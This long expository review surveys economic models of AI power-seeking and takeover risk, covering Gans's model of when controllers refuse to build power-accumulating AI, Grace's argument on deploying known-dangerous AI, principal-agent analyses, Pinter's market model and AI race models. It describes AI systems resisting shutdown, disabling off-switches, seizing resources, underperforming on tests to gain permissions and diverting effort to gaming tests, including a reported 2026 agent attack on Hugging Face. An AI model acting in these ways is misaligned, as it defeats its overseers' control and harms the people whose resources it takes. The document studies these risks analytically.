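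Another commenter doubted that a successful coup would reveal so much, because a disloyal AI might keep the human leader as a figurehead until it no longer needed him. The figure of a tenth is also disputable. The post's author has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so.

### Who controls the controllers

An AI that always obeys its owner solves the control problem for the owner but doesn't protect anyone else from the owner. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that who controls the people in charge of AI matters too, and that tyranny by those people may not be much better than destruction by the machines. He illustrates this with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt gains supreme power over the United States. He interprets the yogurt as the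 economic and political elite that AI will create, rather than AI itself. Gans, whose model of AI restraint comes next, likewise remarks that humans who build power-seeking AI are the greater danger.

In Carvalho's economic argument, elites have always depended on other people's labour for their wealth and their armies. If machines can supply both, elites have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for people who have lost their jobs. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be catastrophic.

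A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that only one person or a small group can win a contest for dominance, so anyone tempted to enter does better to join everyone else in stopping it. That is good advice for most people, but it is less compelling for a head of state or the chief executive of the leading AI company, whose chances of winning are much better.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar agreed that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, but gave several reasons why people might still fail to prevent it. Events may move faster than institutions can respond. People may not notice what is happening, or war and unemployment may distract them. Many of today's elite could also become so rich that they stop resisting. Money would work on people who care about how much they have, but a rival who wants to rule would be much harder to buy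 off.

She also described how this could happen without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, and candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts to people who no longer have jobs. But a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes. Voters can no longer threaten to strike, because nobody needs their work.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power does not by itself establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Hadshar and Carvalho argue that those means depend on people whose cooperation the powerful need, and that need would fade if AI could do most of those people's work. Their explanation applies only once AI can do so, and Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme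 concentration if AI stayed at its present level. Even with more capable AI, systems that developers had trained to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs could provide some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide now.

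## Gans's model of when a controller refuses to build a power-seeking AI

A coup leader who cannot trust his AI has a good reason to leave it switched off. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a formal model of this reasoning. In his model, anyone who could switch on a stronger AI considers what they would own afterwards. Under certain assumptions they would own nothing, so they refuse to switch it on.

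Gans started from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an engineer switches on a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI takes everybody's resources to make more of them and fights anyone who might turn it off. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017), an informal account of the model, Gans writes that the story worried him as an economist because it is a principal-agent problem and because some engineer could certainly end up switching on such a machine. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the usual economic remedies are too imperfect to rule out a large disaster, and that the only sure protection is never to give a powerful agent the chance to act. Gans therefore asks who would choose to switch one on.

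### An economy where the strong take from the weak

Most economic models assume that people trade voluntarily, so they are a poor guide to an AI that can take what it wants. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) instead describes an economy based on coercion.

Suppose three people of different strengths find ten loaves of bread, and each wants six. The strongest takes six, the next takes the remaining four, and the weakest gets none. This is an equilibrium because the strongest has enough and neither of the others can take bread from anyone weaker. Piccione and Rubinstein show that several standard results about competitive markets also hold in the jungle. For example, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This is a low standard, and the division of the bread meets it because the weakest person can eat only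 if one of the others gives something up.

*Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) finds that slightly looser assumptions also allow other equilibria. It traces this to the original rule that a strong person takes from only one weaker person at a time. Gans uses the paper's extension, in which the strong can take from many people at once.

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024), a textbook chapter on the model, counts rank, seniority and the ability to charm people into doing things as forms of strength, along with violence. Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, likewise expects that a superintelligent AI might get its way by persuasion.

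### What the AI takes

Gans arranges people by their strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. A person of strength s holds f(s) resources, and X is the total. Using strength uses up no resources, and the weak cannot form alliances against the strong. The paper does not explain why the strongest person hasn't already taken everything. The reader has to assume that people are content with what they have, or are restrained by something that would not restrain an AI.

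Proposition 1 concerns an AI that is already stronger than everyone (its strength is above 1). The function π(x) gives the value the AI places on having x resources. If π′(X) > 0, where X is all the resources, the AI would still want more when it had everything, and the only equilibrium is one in which it takes everything. An AI with satiable preferences would leave some resources for everyone else.

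A paperclip factory today would leave many resources unused, because it needs little besides metal and machinery. But the AI could invest in technology that makes paperclips from a wider range of materials. Gans supposes that investing θ units of resources lets the AI use r(θ) units in total, and that it invests until one more unit invested makes only one more unit usable, so that r′(θ) = 1. For example, if r(θ) = 2√θ, the AI invests 1 unit, can use 2, and has 1 left for making paperclips.

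It is also hard to make the AI satiable by asking for a fixed number of paperclips. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make a million could never be fully certain it had counted correctly, so it might make more to be safe or use up resources checking its count.

So far the AI's strength has been a given. Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no strength and has to buy it. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. An AI of strength y can take the holdings of everyone weaker, so it chooses y to maximise

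∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y),

which is what it takes minus what it spends on becoming strong enough to take it.

Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to choose y = 1 and take everything. The first is that f(s) > c′(s) at every s, so each person's holdings are worth more than the extra strength needed to take them. The second is that f′(s) ≤ c″(s) at every s and f(1) > c′(1), so the gain from each further step never rises but is still positive when the AI reaches the strongest person. The gain must then be positive at every earlier step too, which makes the second condition a special case of the first.

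Suppose everybody holds the same amount, so f(s) = 1 and the total is 1. If c(s) = s²/4, the marginal cost of strength is s/2, which is never more than 1/2, while the next person always holds 1. The AI therefore continues to y = 1. It takes 1, spends 0.25 on strength, and keeps 0.75.

If strength is four times as expensive, with c(s) = s², its marginal cost is 2s. This reaches 1 at s = 0.5, so the AI stops there. It takes the holdings of the weaker half of humanity, spends 0.25, and is left with 0.25. Becoming the strongest, at y = 1, would leave it with nothing, because that would cost as much as everyone owns.

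Gans adds that the AI can only use resources it has already taken to fund each step. It can do so in both examples, but the result changes if the strong own most of the wealth. Suppose f(s) = 3s² and c(s) = s²/2. The total is still 1, and an AI that reached y = 1 would keep 0.5. But the weakest people own almost nothing. To reach y = 0.3, the AI would need 0.045 but would have taken only 0.027, so it never gets started. A backer who lent it about 2 per cent of all resources would cover the shortfall. Gans notes that philosophers usually expect an AI to find its first resources by persuading people or selling them services, but a wealthy controller could provide them.

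### When switching on an AI means losing everything

Gans defines a control problem for an "initial agent", who may be a person or a machine and who can switch on an AI. The problem exists when all three of these conditions hold:

1. The AI and the initial agent have different interests.
2. The AI wants more resources than the initial agent and everyone weaker own between them.
3. The AI is stronger than the initial agent.

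In the jungle, an initial agent in this position loses everything by switching on the AI.

If any one of the conditions fails, the control problem disappears. Suppose again that everybody holds the same amount and the controller has strength 0.6. The controller and everyone weaker then together own 0.6 of all resources. An AI that wants only 0.3 can take it all from people weaker than the controller, without touching the controller's share. The controller is safe, but the people the AI robs bear an externality.

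An off-switch may not solve the problem, because an AI that wants to keep making paperclips has a reason to disable it. Gans considers a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the AI leaves the switch alone because it shares the human's interests and assumes that the human may know something it does not. He replies that this AI has no conflict of interest with the human, so there was no control problem to begin with.

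### Why the paperclip AI refuses

The paperclip AI in Proposition 2 could make itself stronger. Gans removes that ability with two assumptions. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals. A2 is that gaining power requires capabilities for accumulating power. Together they mean that a paperclip AI that wants more power has to build and switch on a separate AI to gain it.

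Gans defends A1 with the old economic idea that specialists do better work. A paperclip AI might build one specialist AI to find out how to turn wood into a suitable metal, and another to attack buildings and tear them down for scrap. The first does research, which leaves the paperclip AI no weaker. The second is more dangerous, because if it can seize buildings, it may also be able to seize the paperclip factory.

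According to Gans's Proposition 3, only an AI that itself accumulates power will switch on a power-accumulating AI under A1 and A2. Suppose a paperclip AI has no strength and gets 0.01 of the world's resources through trade, which it turns into paperclips. If it switches on a power-accumulating AI, the new AI is stronger and can take the 0.01. The new AI's only goal is power, so it spends everything it takes on getting more. The paperclip AI would then have nothing left to make paperclips with, so it refuses to switch the new AI on.

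Gans argues that the controller would refuse to build a power-accumulating AI even if that AI had to hand over whatever it did not spend on power. In the example with c(s) = s², an AI that wanted resources stopped at y = 0.5 and kept 0.25. One that wanted strength for its own sake would continue towards y = 1 and spend everything on getting there, leaving nothing to hand over.

By contrast, a research AI gains no power, and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI won't switch on a power-accumulating AI either, because Proposition 3 applies to it too. The paperclip AI can therefore use the research AI safely, and the engineer can safely switch on the paperclip AI.

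Gans concludes that such AIs would get all their resources through voluntary trade, so a paperclip AI could not make people worse off. But if the AI buys up most of the world's steel, the price rises, and a carmaker who never traded with it is worse off. His result also rules out only an AI that takes things by superior strength, so a controller who wants to become rich and influential through trade can still build an AI for that.

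### The same argument for human controllers

The initial agent in the proof does not have to be a machine. If the conditions of Proposition 2 hold, a power-accumulating AI eventually becomes stronger than everybody, so an initial agent of any strength faces a control problem. A human who understood this would leave the power-accumulating AI off, for the same reason that the paperclip AI would. Even a human who wanted power would make this decision, because the AI would be accumulating power for itself.

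The conclusion is weaker when gaining power takes a lot of resources. If c(s) = s², an AI that a state of strength 0.8 builds to gather resources will stop at a strength of 0.5. The state remains stronger and could take back whatever the AI had gathered, so it can build the AI without risk to itself, even though half of humanity loses everything. In this model, fear of losing control deters a controller only if the AI might become stronger than the controller.

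### Three ways the refusal can fail

Gans doubts that a controller could make a power-accumulating AI hand resources back. He considers an AI whose goal is to gather enough power, take the resources, deliver them to the paperclip AI and then switch itself off. It would have a reason to stay on as long as it saw some chance that its owner would need it again, and a reason to keep gathering power as long as it saw some chance of needing more. Switching off is irreversible, so even small doubts could keep it running, to its owner's detriment.

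This reply holds only if the AI puts completing its task above its owner's order to stop. If developers can train AI systems to accept shutdown when they are uncertain, the conflict of interest mostly disappears.

A paperclip AI may also find it easier than a human controller to build a successor that shares its goal. The control problem arises because people can't write down everything they care about. Making paperclips is a much simpler goal, so the AI might be able to copy it into its successor. Both machines would then have the same goal, and Proposition 3 would no longer apply. The AI can reuse its goal directly if the goal is stored as a separate piece of code. If the goal is spread through a network of learned numbers, the AI could copy the whole network but might alter the goal when it made the copy more capable.

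Refusal can also fail if one integrated system improves itself. It then faces no threat from a second AI, so Proposition 2 applies again, and the AI takes everything whenever gaining power takes few enough resources. This outcome depends on whether the system can ensure that its improved self keeps its original goals. In the informal version, Gans suggests that an AI might refrain from improving itself because its goals could change without its noticing. In the paper, he says he cannot settle the question and recommends it to AI researchers and philosophers as the question to work on.

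An integrated system is riskier for a human controller. If A1 holds, the engineer can switch on a paperclip AI and rely on it not to switch on dangerous successors. If A1 is false, the paperclip AI may itself become the dangerous successor, so the engineer has to be much more careful even with requests that seem harmless.

The third possibility is that a controller wrongly believes he has control. Proposition 3 is about a superintelligent AI that understands all the consequences of its choice, and human controllers lack that understanding. A person who thinks the new AI shares his interests, or that his off-switch will work, sees no control problem and goes ahead. The model's prediction of refusal applies only to well-informed controllers.

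### How good the odds have to be

According to Digitopoly, the paperclip AI must be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before it develops dangerous capabilities. But a controller who stands to gain enough might accept some risk of losing control. Gans does not calculate how much risk, but his model would need only a small extension to calculate it.

Suppose the controller holds w in resources, and strengthening the AI uses up c(s) = s²/4, so that the AI takes everything and has 0.75 left. With probability p, the controller keeps control of the AI and receives the 0.75. Otherwise, the AI keeps it and the controller has nothing. If the controller values every unit of resources equally, switching on the AI is worth 0.75p on average, and leaving it off is worth w. The controller therefore switches it on when p > w/0.75.

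Controllers who hold less will therefore accept a lower chance of keeping control. One who holds 0.1 accepts if that chance is above 13 per cent, while one who holds 0.5 needs more than 67 per cent. One who already holds 0.75 has nothing to gain.

The table also includes a more cautious controller, who values resources by their square root, so four times the resources are only twice as good. This controller accepts when p > √(w/0.75).

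| Controller's holding w | Chance of control needed, every unit worth the same | Chance of control needed, cautious controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13% | 3.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 82% |
| 0.75 | no chance is enough | no chance is enough |

Caution raises the thresholds but leaves their order the same.

In these units, 1 is the total of everything people own. A controller that owned 0.1 would be something like a great power, and most companies would own less than 0.001. If such a company valued every unit equally, it would accept a chance of success that most people would call hopeless.

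The result poses a problem for Gans's own example. A paperclip AI that gets 0.01 from trade and values every paperclip equally should switch on the power-accumulating AI if it thinks it has more than a 1.3 per cent chance of keeping control. Gans's proof avoids this by assuming the paperclip AI has no chance. He relies on that AI to refuse, but if its chance is small but real, it would be one of the first to switch on the power-accumulating AI because it owns so little.

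The same arithmetic applies if the AI reliably hands over part of what it gathers. A controller with 0.1 gains if the AI hands over more than 13 per cent of the 0.75, so even an AI that keeps most of what it gathers could be worth having.

Real controllers would be more reluctant if their AI might lose or if they had a safer alternative. The model assumes that the AI is certain to win, so p is only the chance of keeping control. If the AI had a 20 per cent chance of defeating everybody else and the controller a 50 per cent chance of keeping control afterwards, p would be 10 per cent. If a restricted system would turn the 0.1 into 0.2 without risk, the controller would demand a p of 27 per cent instead of 13. A controller who could save half of the 0.1 from a failure would accept a lower p, of 7 per cent.

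Misjudging the chance of keeping control matters most near the threshold. Suppose a controller with 0.5 believes this chance is 80 per cent when it is really 40. The controller expects switching on the AI to be worth 0.6 on average, which is more than 0.5, and so switches it on. The true average is only 0.3, so a controller who knew the real chance would refuse.

### Later work and Gans's own conclusion

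The journal AI & Society published *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* in 2026, more than eight years after Gans first posted it. Few economists seem to have engaged with it. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists three citations of the working paper.

Gans returned to human controllers in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in Management Science. In this later model, the dangers are real, safe products are possible, and some funders will give up profit to make them. A developer with such funders still cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking firms might release. It can only compete with those products afterwards, so one controller's refusal does little to stop the others.

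In 2018, Gans thought his argument made an accidental paperclip disaster less likely, but he did not claim that it made people safe. He thought the greater risk was "an old-fashioned one", in which a human builds an AI to acquire power and the AI succeeds. That person may lose everything to the AI. But someone who owns little, or who is too confident of keeping control, may try it anyway, and if they do keep control, they will be strong enough to take what everyone else has.

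## Why people may deploy an AI they know to be dangerous

In Gans's argument, controllers leave a dangerous AI switched off because they would lose what they own. But when an AI endangers all of humanity, most of the loss falls on other people, and a controller who cares little about them may deploy it anyway. Katja Grace makes this point in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), a reply to the idea that almost nobody would want to deploy an AI whose goals threaten human survival.

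Grace argues that someone can strongly want humanity to survive and still gain from an action that endangers it. This can happen when the AI is useful to them, the disaster is uncertain or distant enough not to outweigh the benefit, and they do not value humanity's survival radically more than everything else. They need not be malicious or mistaken about the danger.

### One developer and a 1 per cent risk

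In one of Grace's examples, a developer must either deploy a model larger than any before it or try to call off the project. He believes models will threaten humanity at some size, but he doesn't know what size, and he puts the chance that this model is dangerous at 1 per cent. Calling off the project would badly damage his career. He values humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as his career, so the damage to his career outweighs the 1 per cent risk for him.

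Suppose someone deciding whether to deploy an AI puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and values humanity's future at ten of his own careers. His expected loss from deploying is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 careers, so he deploys if he would lose more than a tenth of his career by stopping. In general, he deploys when c > pH, where p is the chance of disaster, H is the value he places on humanity's future and c is what he would lose by stopping, with H and c measured in careers. If stopping would end his career (c = 1), then at H = 10 he stops only if he puts the risk above 10 per cent, and at a 1 per cent risk he stops only if he values humanity's future at more than 100 careers.

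Suppose a million people would each lose the equivalent of one career in the disaster. Their expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 careers, which is 100,000 times the loss the developer counts. If he counted everyone's losses and the only benefit were his own career, he would deploy only if the risk were below one in a million.

This calculation leaves out what other people gain from the model. If the model is worth 20,000 careers to the public, deploying it is a good bet for society too. But the public's gain affects the developer's decision only to the extent that he can charge for it or the law makes him pay for the harm.

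### Small risks from many people

In Grace's other example, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. She believes that the AI has bad motives and that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, which she cares about. But hiring the AI would add very little to the problem, and avoiding it would cost her $9,900.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping humanity in control is worth $10 million to her, and that each case given to an AI lawyer raises the chance of losing control by one in a billion. Her choice then costs her one cent in expectation. If 100 million people make the same choice, the chance rises by 10 percentage points, which costs each of them $1 million in expectation. Each saves only $9,900, so they would all have been far better off if nobody had used the AI, even though each did better by using it, whatever the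 others did.

Carlsmith compares deploying an AI known to be dangerous to emitting carbon. One deployment may not raise the risk by much, but the misbehaviour of many separate systems can add up to a catastrophe that no single system would have caused.

Risks also add up over time. The LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept a risk of extinction once will find reasons to accept it again. If a hundred models in a row each carry a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A commenter objected that a laboratory might expect its own success to end the series, because a safe and very capable AI could prevent later disasters. A laboratory that believes this has even more reason to go ahead.

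The commenter also pointed out that if one laboratory stops, others will probably build the system instead. Grace makes the same point about individuals. If somebody else would deploy the model with probability r, the developer's refusal removes only a fraction 1 − r of the risk. If r is 90 per cent, his expected loss from deploying is 0.01 careers instead of 0.1. If everyone is certain that the others will go ahead, nobody sees any added risk in joining them. They may then all deploy a system that each would have refused to deploy if the decision had been theirs alone.

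If AI really does threaten extinction, Grace expects situations in which people may knowingly deploy a dangerous AI to be common. In many scenarios, the disaster comes decades after the decisions that caused it. People usually give strangers in the future much less weight than themselves today, and many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity lasts. An AI that aggressively mines coal could serve a coal company well for years before it had enough resources and control to do serious damage. These expectations are reasonable, but Grace does not measure how many people would accept the later danger for the earlier benefit.

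### When an owner gains from a misaligned agent

Grace assumes that a badly motivated AI can still be useful to the person who deploys it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when this is true. They note that people often delegate to imperfectly aligned agents, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how closely the agent's goals match the owner's, how accurate its beliefs are, and which options it has available (its reach).

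In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Her best strategy is to always open it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob has a clue that rules out one of the two wrong values. If he shared Alice's goals and chose for her, she would earn 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more than Alice does or 3 less, with equal probability. He therefore opens some boxes he should leave shut and leaves shut some he should open, so she earns only 1.92 on average. Alice loses more from his bias than she gains from his clue, so she should decide for herself.

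Delegating can become worthwhile when the agent has access to more options than the person does. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and earns 0.67 on average. Bob has the same goals and beliefs but also has access to two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice would gain from delegating as long as Bob kept less than 1.23 for himself. Even an agent that tried to give her as little as possible would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best. But greater access can also let a hostile agent do her much more harm.

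Herrmann and colleagues also prove that an owner willing to hand over every possible decision needs an agent with almost perfectly aligned goals. This matters for power-seeking AI because an open-ended order to acquire wealth is much closer to handing over every decision than an order to book a flight. However, an owner who only needs to gain on average can accept more misalignment.

### How much an abler agent can take

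Economists have studied delegation to self-interested agents for decades. An agent can gain more than its necessary pay because the principal, who delegates the work, can't see everything the agent knows and does. Economists call this extra gain an agency rent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers the economic theory of delegation a robust framework for the problems that AI agents raise. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) also supports this approach, because AI agents can know things their principals don't and can secretly pursue their own goals.

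The economist Robin Hanson used the theory to argue against a catastrophe scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems gradually gain influence until humans lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson writes that he knows of nothing in the literature that supports such an extreme failure. Economic models typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent can be, yet the agents in these models still earn modest rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with abler ones.

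But the principal in most of these models is also rational, knows every action the agent could take and can rely on a court to enforce the contract. The owner of an AI much cleverer than any human might have none of these advantages. Agency rents also measure only what the agent gains while doing its job. For example, a minister who saves his salary and later uses it to hire an army may do the child very little harm until the coup.

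Hanson is right that a more capable agent doesn't automatically make its principal poorer. Suppose an owner earns 1 alone, or 6 with an AI that earns 10 and keeps 4. An AI that earns 100 could keep 90 and still leave the owner with 10. Going by income alone, the owner should prefer the second AI, even though it ends up with nine times as much as the owner. That choice could still be a mistake, depending on what the AI can do with its 90.

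Hanson allowed that the relationship between humans and AI might be special, but thought that anyone who claims this should have to show it. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give some reasons to think it may be. They compare training an AI to writing a contract that can't cover every case, so even the AI's designer can't be sure what it is trying to achieve. They also warn that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour could have large effects once many agents interact, so economists should not simply relabel the humans in their models as AI.

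*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) suggests that the usefulness of testing an AI depends on how ability and bias are related. In its model, a designer tests an AI and then decides what to permit it to do. The AI can understate its ability but can't overstate it. If abler systems are less biased, the designer can give wider permissions to systems that prove their ability, which gives capable systems a reason to prove it. She can then do as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias. If abler systems are more biased, she would want to restrict them more, so they have a reason to underperform on the test. She then learns nothing useful from the results and can do no better than to give every system the same permissions.

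### Whether market prices keep AI agents at work

An owner whose AI wastes resources loses money, so one might hope that markets would limit the damage. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines this hope with a model of a whole economy. Events happen in four steps:

1. Each firm's owner decides how much AI capacity to install.
2. The firm's AI agent divides this capacity between useful work and a task that nobody authorised.
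3. The owner hires workers, and wages adjust until firms want exactly as many workers as there are.
4. A disaster that affects every firm may destroy part of the economy's output.

The unauthorised task raises a score that the owner doesn't care about. For example, an agent meant to write software might work on passing the tests without improving the software. The owner knows the agent's goal but can't control how it uses the capacity.

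If the agent diverts an amount b of its capacity A, it has A − b left for useful work. It chooses b to maximise

m × profit(A − b) + ψ ln(1 + b/b₀).

Here m is the share of income people can expect to keep after the possible disaster, ψ is the weight the agent gives its score, and b₀ governs how quickly the benefit of further diversion falls.

The probability of the disaster is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion across all firms and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. One reason diversion raises this probability is that an agent can damage systems outside its own firm. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

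Falling wages discourage agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The wage then falls, and cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable. Since the agent also values profit, it has a reason to return to useful work. If ψ is low enough, this stops diversion altogether, so an agent with a misaligned objective may never act on it.

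An agent that expects a disaster has less reason to do useful work, because a disaster destroys profits but doesn't change the agent's score. If each agent expects the others to divert a lot, it also expects a disaster, and so it diverts a lot itself.

In Pinter's main example, this gives three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. The remaining figures in the table follow from his equations and parameters.

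| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Expected share of income people keep | Output before any disaster (no diversion = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.99 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.92 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 0.66 |

The agents have the same goals in all three rows and differ only in what they expect. The middle equilibrium is unstable, because agents who expect slightly more than 35 per cent diversion will divert more than they expected. At 87 per cent diversion, useful AI is so scarce that another unit would add about five times as much to profits, before any disaster, as it would at 3 per cent. But people can expect to keep only 2 per cent of their income, so the agents continue to divert.

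The example's ψ of 0.023 is in the range where both good and bad outcomes are possible. Agents divert nothing when ψ is below about 0.017, and only the high-diversion outcome remains when it is above about 0.027. If a disaster reduced the agent's score by the same proportion as profits, this feedback would disappear, but diversion could still put other people's income at risk.

Owners can foresee this and still install too much AI. Each owner correctly predicts what his own agent will do, but takes wages and the chance of disaster as given, because one small firm can't change either. When all firms expand, they compete for the same workers and bid up wages, which makes useful AI less profitable and encourages diversion. That raises the chance of disaster, which encourages still more diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, owners install 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with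 about 0.86.

With two industries, the market can also install too little AI capacity. In another of his examples, AI agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity from useful work in one industry and 0.25 per cent in the other. Expanding the second industry makes the first one's product scarcer and more expensive, which draws the agents there back to useful work. A tax on AI capacity can therefore help or harm, depending on which industry pays it.

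Owners can also spend money checking their agents, for instance with hidden tests. Pinter finds that people benefit if firms shift a little spending from capacity to checks, because agents then divert less without loss of useful output.

Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values and collected twelve sets of answers. Under their central estimates, agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity, the chance of a disaster over a year is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, and there is no second, worse equilibrium. But the models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply a chance of disaster of about 68 and 83 per cent. All these figures rest on the models' guesses, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

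The model's main limitation when applied to power-seeking AI is that diversion only improves the agent's score. An agent that diverted capacity to gather money or computing power would have more resources the next time. Lower wages would do little to stop an agent that could eventually support itself without its owner's profits.

### Controllers who would suffer too

People who deploy a deadly AI could die along with everyone else, and Carlsmith lists harm to them and their loved ones among the reasons that should deter them. But fear for themselves leads them to consider only what they would lose, and not the harm to everyone else.

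A leader may deploy an AI it knows to be dangerous because it counts its own possible loss but not other people's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this with two rivals who would both suffer from a disaster. Suppose deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π, and each rival loses D if it doesn't. A leader who fully counts its own loss, but not its rival's, deploys when the value of success exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Counting both losses raises that threshold to (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 10, the leader deploys if success is worth more than about 2.2, but it should be worth at least 3.3 to justify the risk to both. If a million people would each lose 10, the threshold should be about 1.1 million.

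People who discount the future also give less weight to a disaster the later it comes. If somebody discounts at 3 per cent a year and would otherwise value every year equally, without end, extinction in 50 years removes only 22 per cent of the total value. An AI that made the next 50 years 29 per cent better would make up for that loss. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it would have to make those years more than two and a half times as good. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that faster growth can outweigh even certain extinction at a later date for a planner who cares about everyone but discounts the future. A planner who does not discount would never accept that trade.

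Grace's argument is much weaker when the danger is large and immediate. Her developer values humanity's future ten times as much as his career, so a 50 per cent risk of losing that future is an expected loss of five times the value of his career. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that people would deploy a system they expected to kill them next week.

Some people value humanity's survival far more than Grace's developer does. Somebody who values it at 1,000 careers would see a 1 per cent risk as an expected loss of ten careers and refuse to deploy. But one refusal is not enough if others can build the same system. If 20 developers decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 12 per cent. Whoever goes ahead will probably be among those who care least or who most underestimate the danger.

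Caring more about humanity can be a reason to deploy. Suppose this developer values humanity as much as 1,000 of his own careers. He believes that his model poses a 1 per cent risk to humanity, that a careless rival's poses a 3 per cent risk, and that the rival will deploy unless he deploys first. His expected loss is then equal to ten careers if he deploys and 30 if he refuses. The more he values humanity, the larger this difference becomes. But he may be wrong about which model is safer, and the rival may deploy its model anyway.

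A very large deployer has better reasons for restraint, because it would bear more of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a disaster would destroy 1,000 units of wealth, deployment carries a 1 per cent risk of it, and the deployer gains 1. The world loses 10 on average, so a deployer that would bear more than a tenth of the loss refuses. A company with a thousandth of the world's wealth expects to lose only 0.01 and goes ahead. A government whose citizens own a twentieth expects them to lose 0.5 and also goes ahead, even if it cares about every one of them. A great power with a quarter expects to lose 2.5 and refuses. Such a power is also less able to claim that somebody else would do the same anyway.

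Pinter also considers a provider that runs the AI for many firms and takes into account how its choices affect all of them. It gains from the lower wages that diversion causes, which makes it less careful, but it also bears more of the common risk. With his parameters, at the equilibrium where agents divert 3 per cent, a provider serving a tenth of all firms would value an extra unit of useful work about 2.4 times as much as one too small to affect the market would. Where agents divert 87 per cent, it would value that unit only about 7 per cent more, because disaster is almost certain whatever it does.

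## Races to build the most capable AI first

A developer who expects a careless rival to deploy first has a reason to hurry, and the rival may reason the same way. Race models are games in which rivals give up some safety to move faster because finishing first is worth more. They help explain why people who all prefer a slower pace might not slow down. But they can't show that racing leads to power-seeking AI without a further premise about what hurried developers build.

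### Skipping safety to win

An early model, which most later ones cite, comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
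4. That AI works with probability s, using the winner's s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win raises its expected payoff by s × e, because it now has a chance s of getting 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the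 teams take full precautions.

When µ is 1, the largest possible gap in capability counts as much as all of a team's precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
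| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

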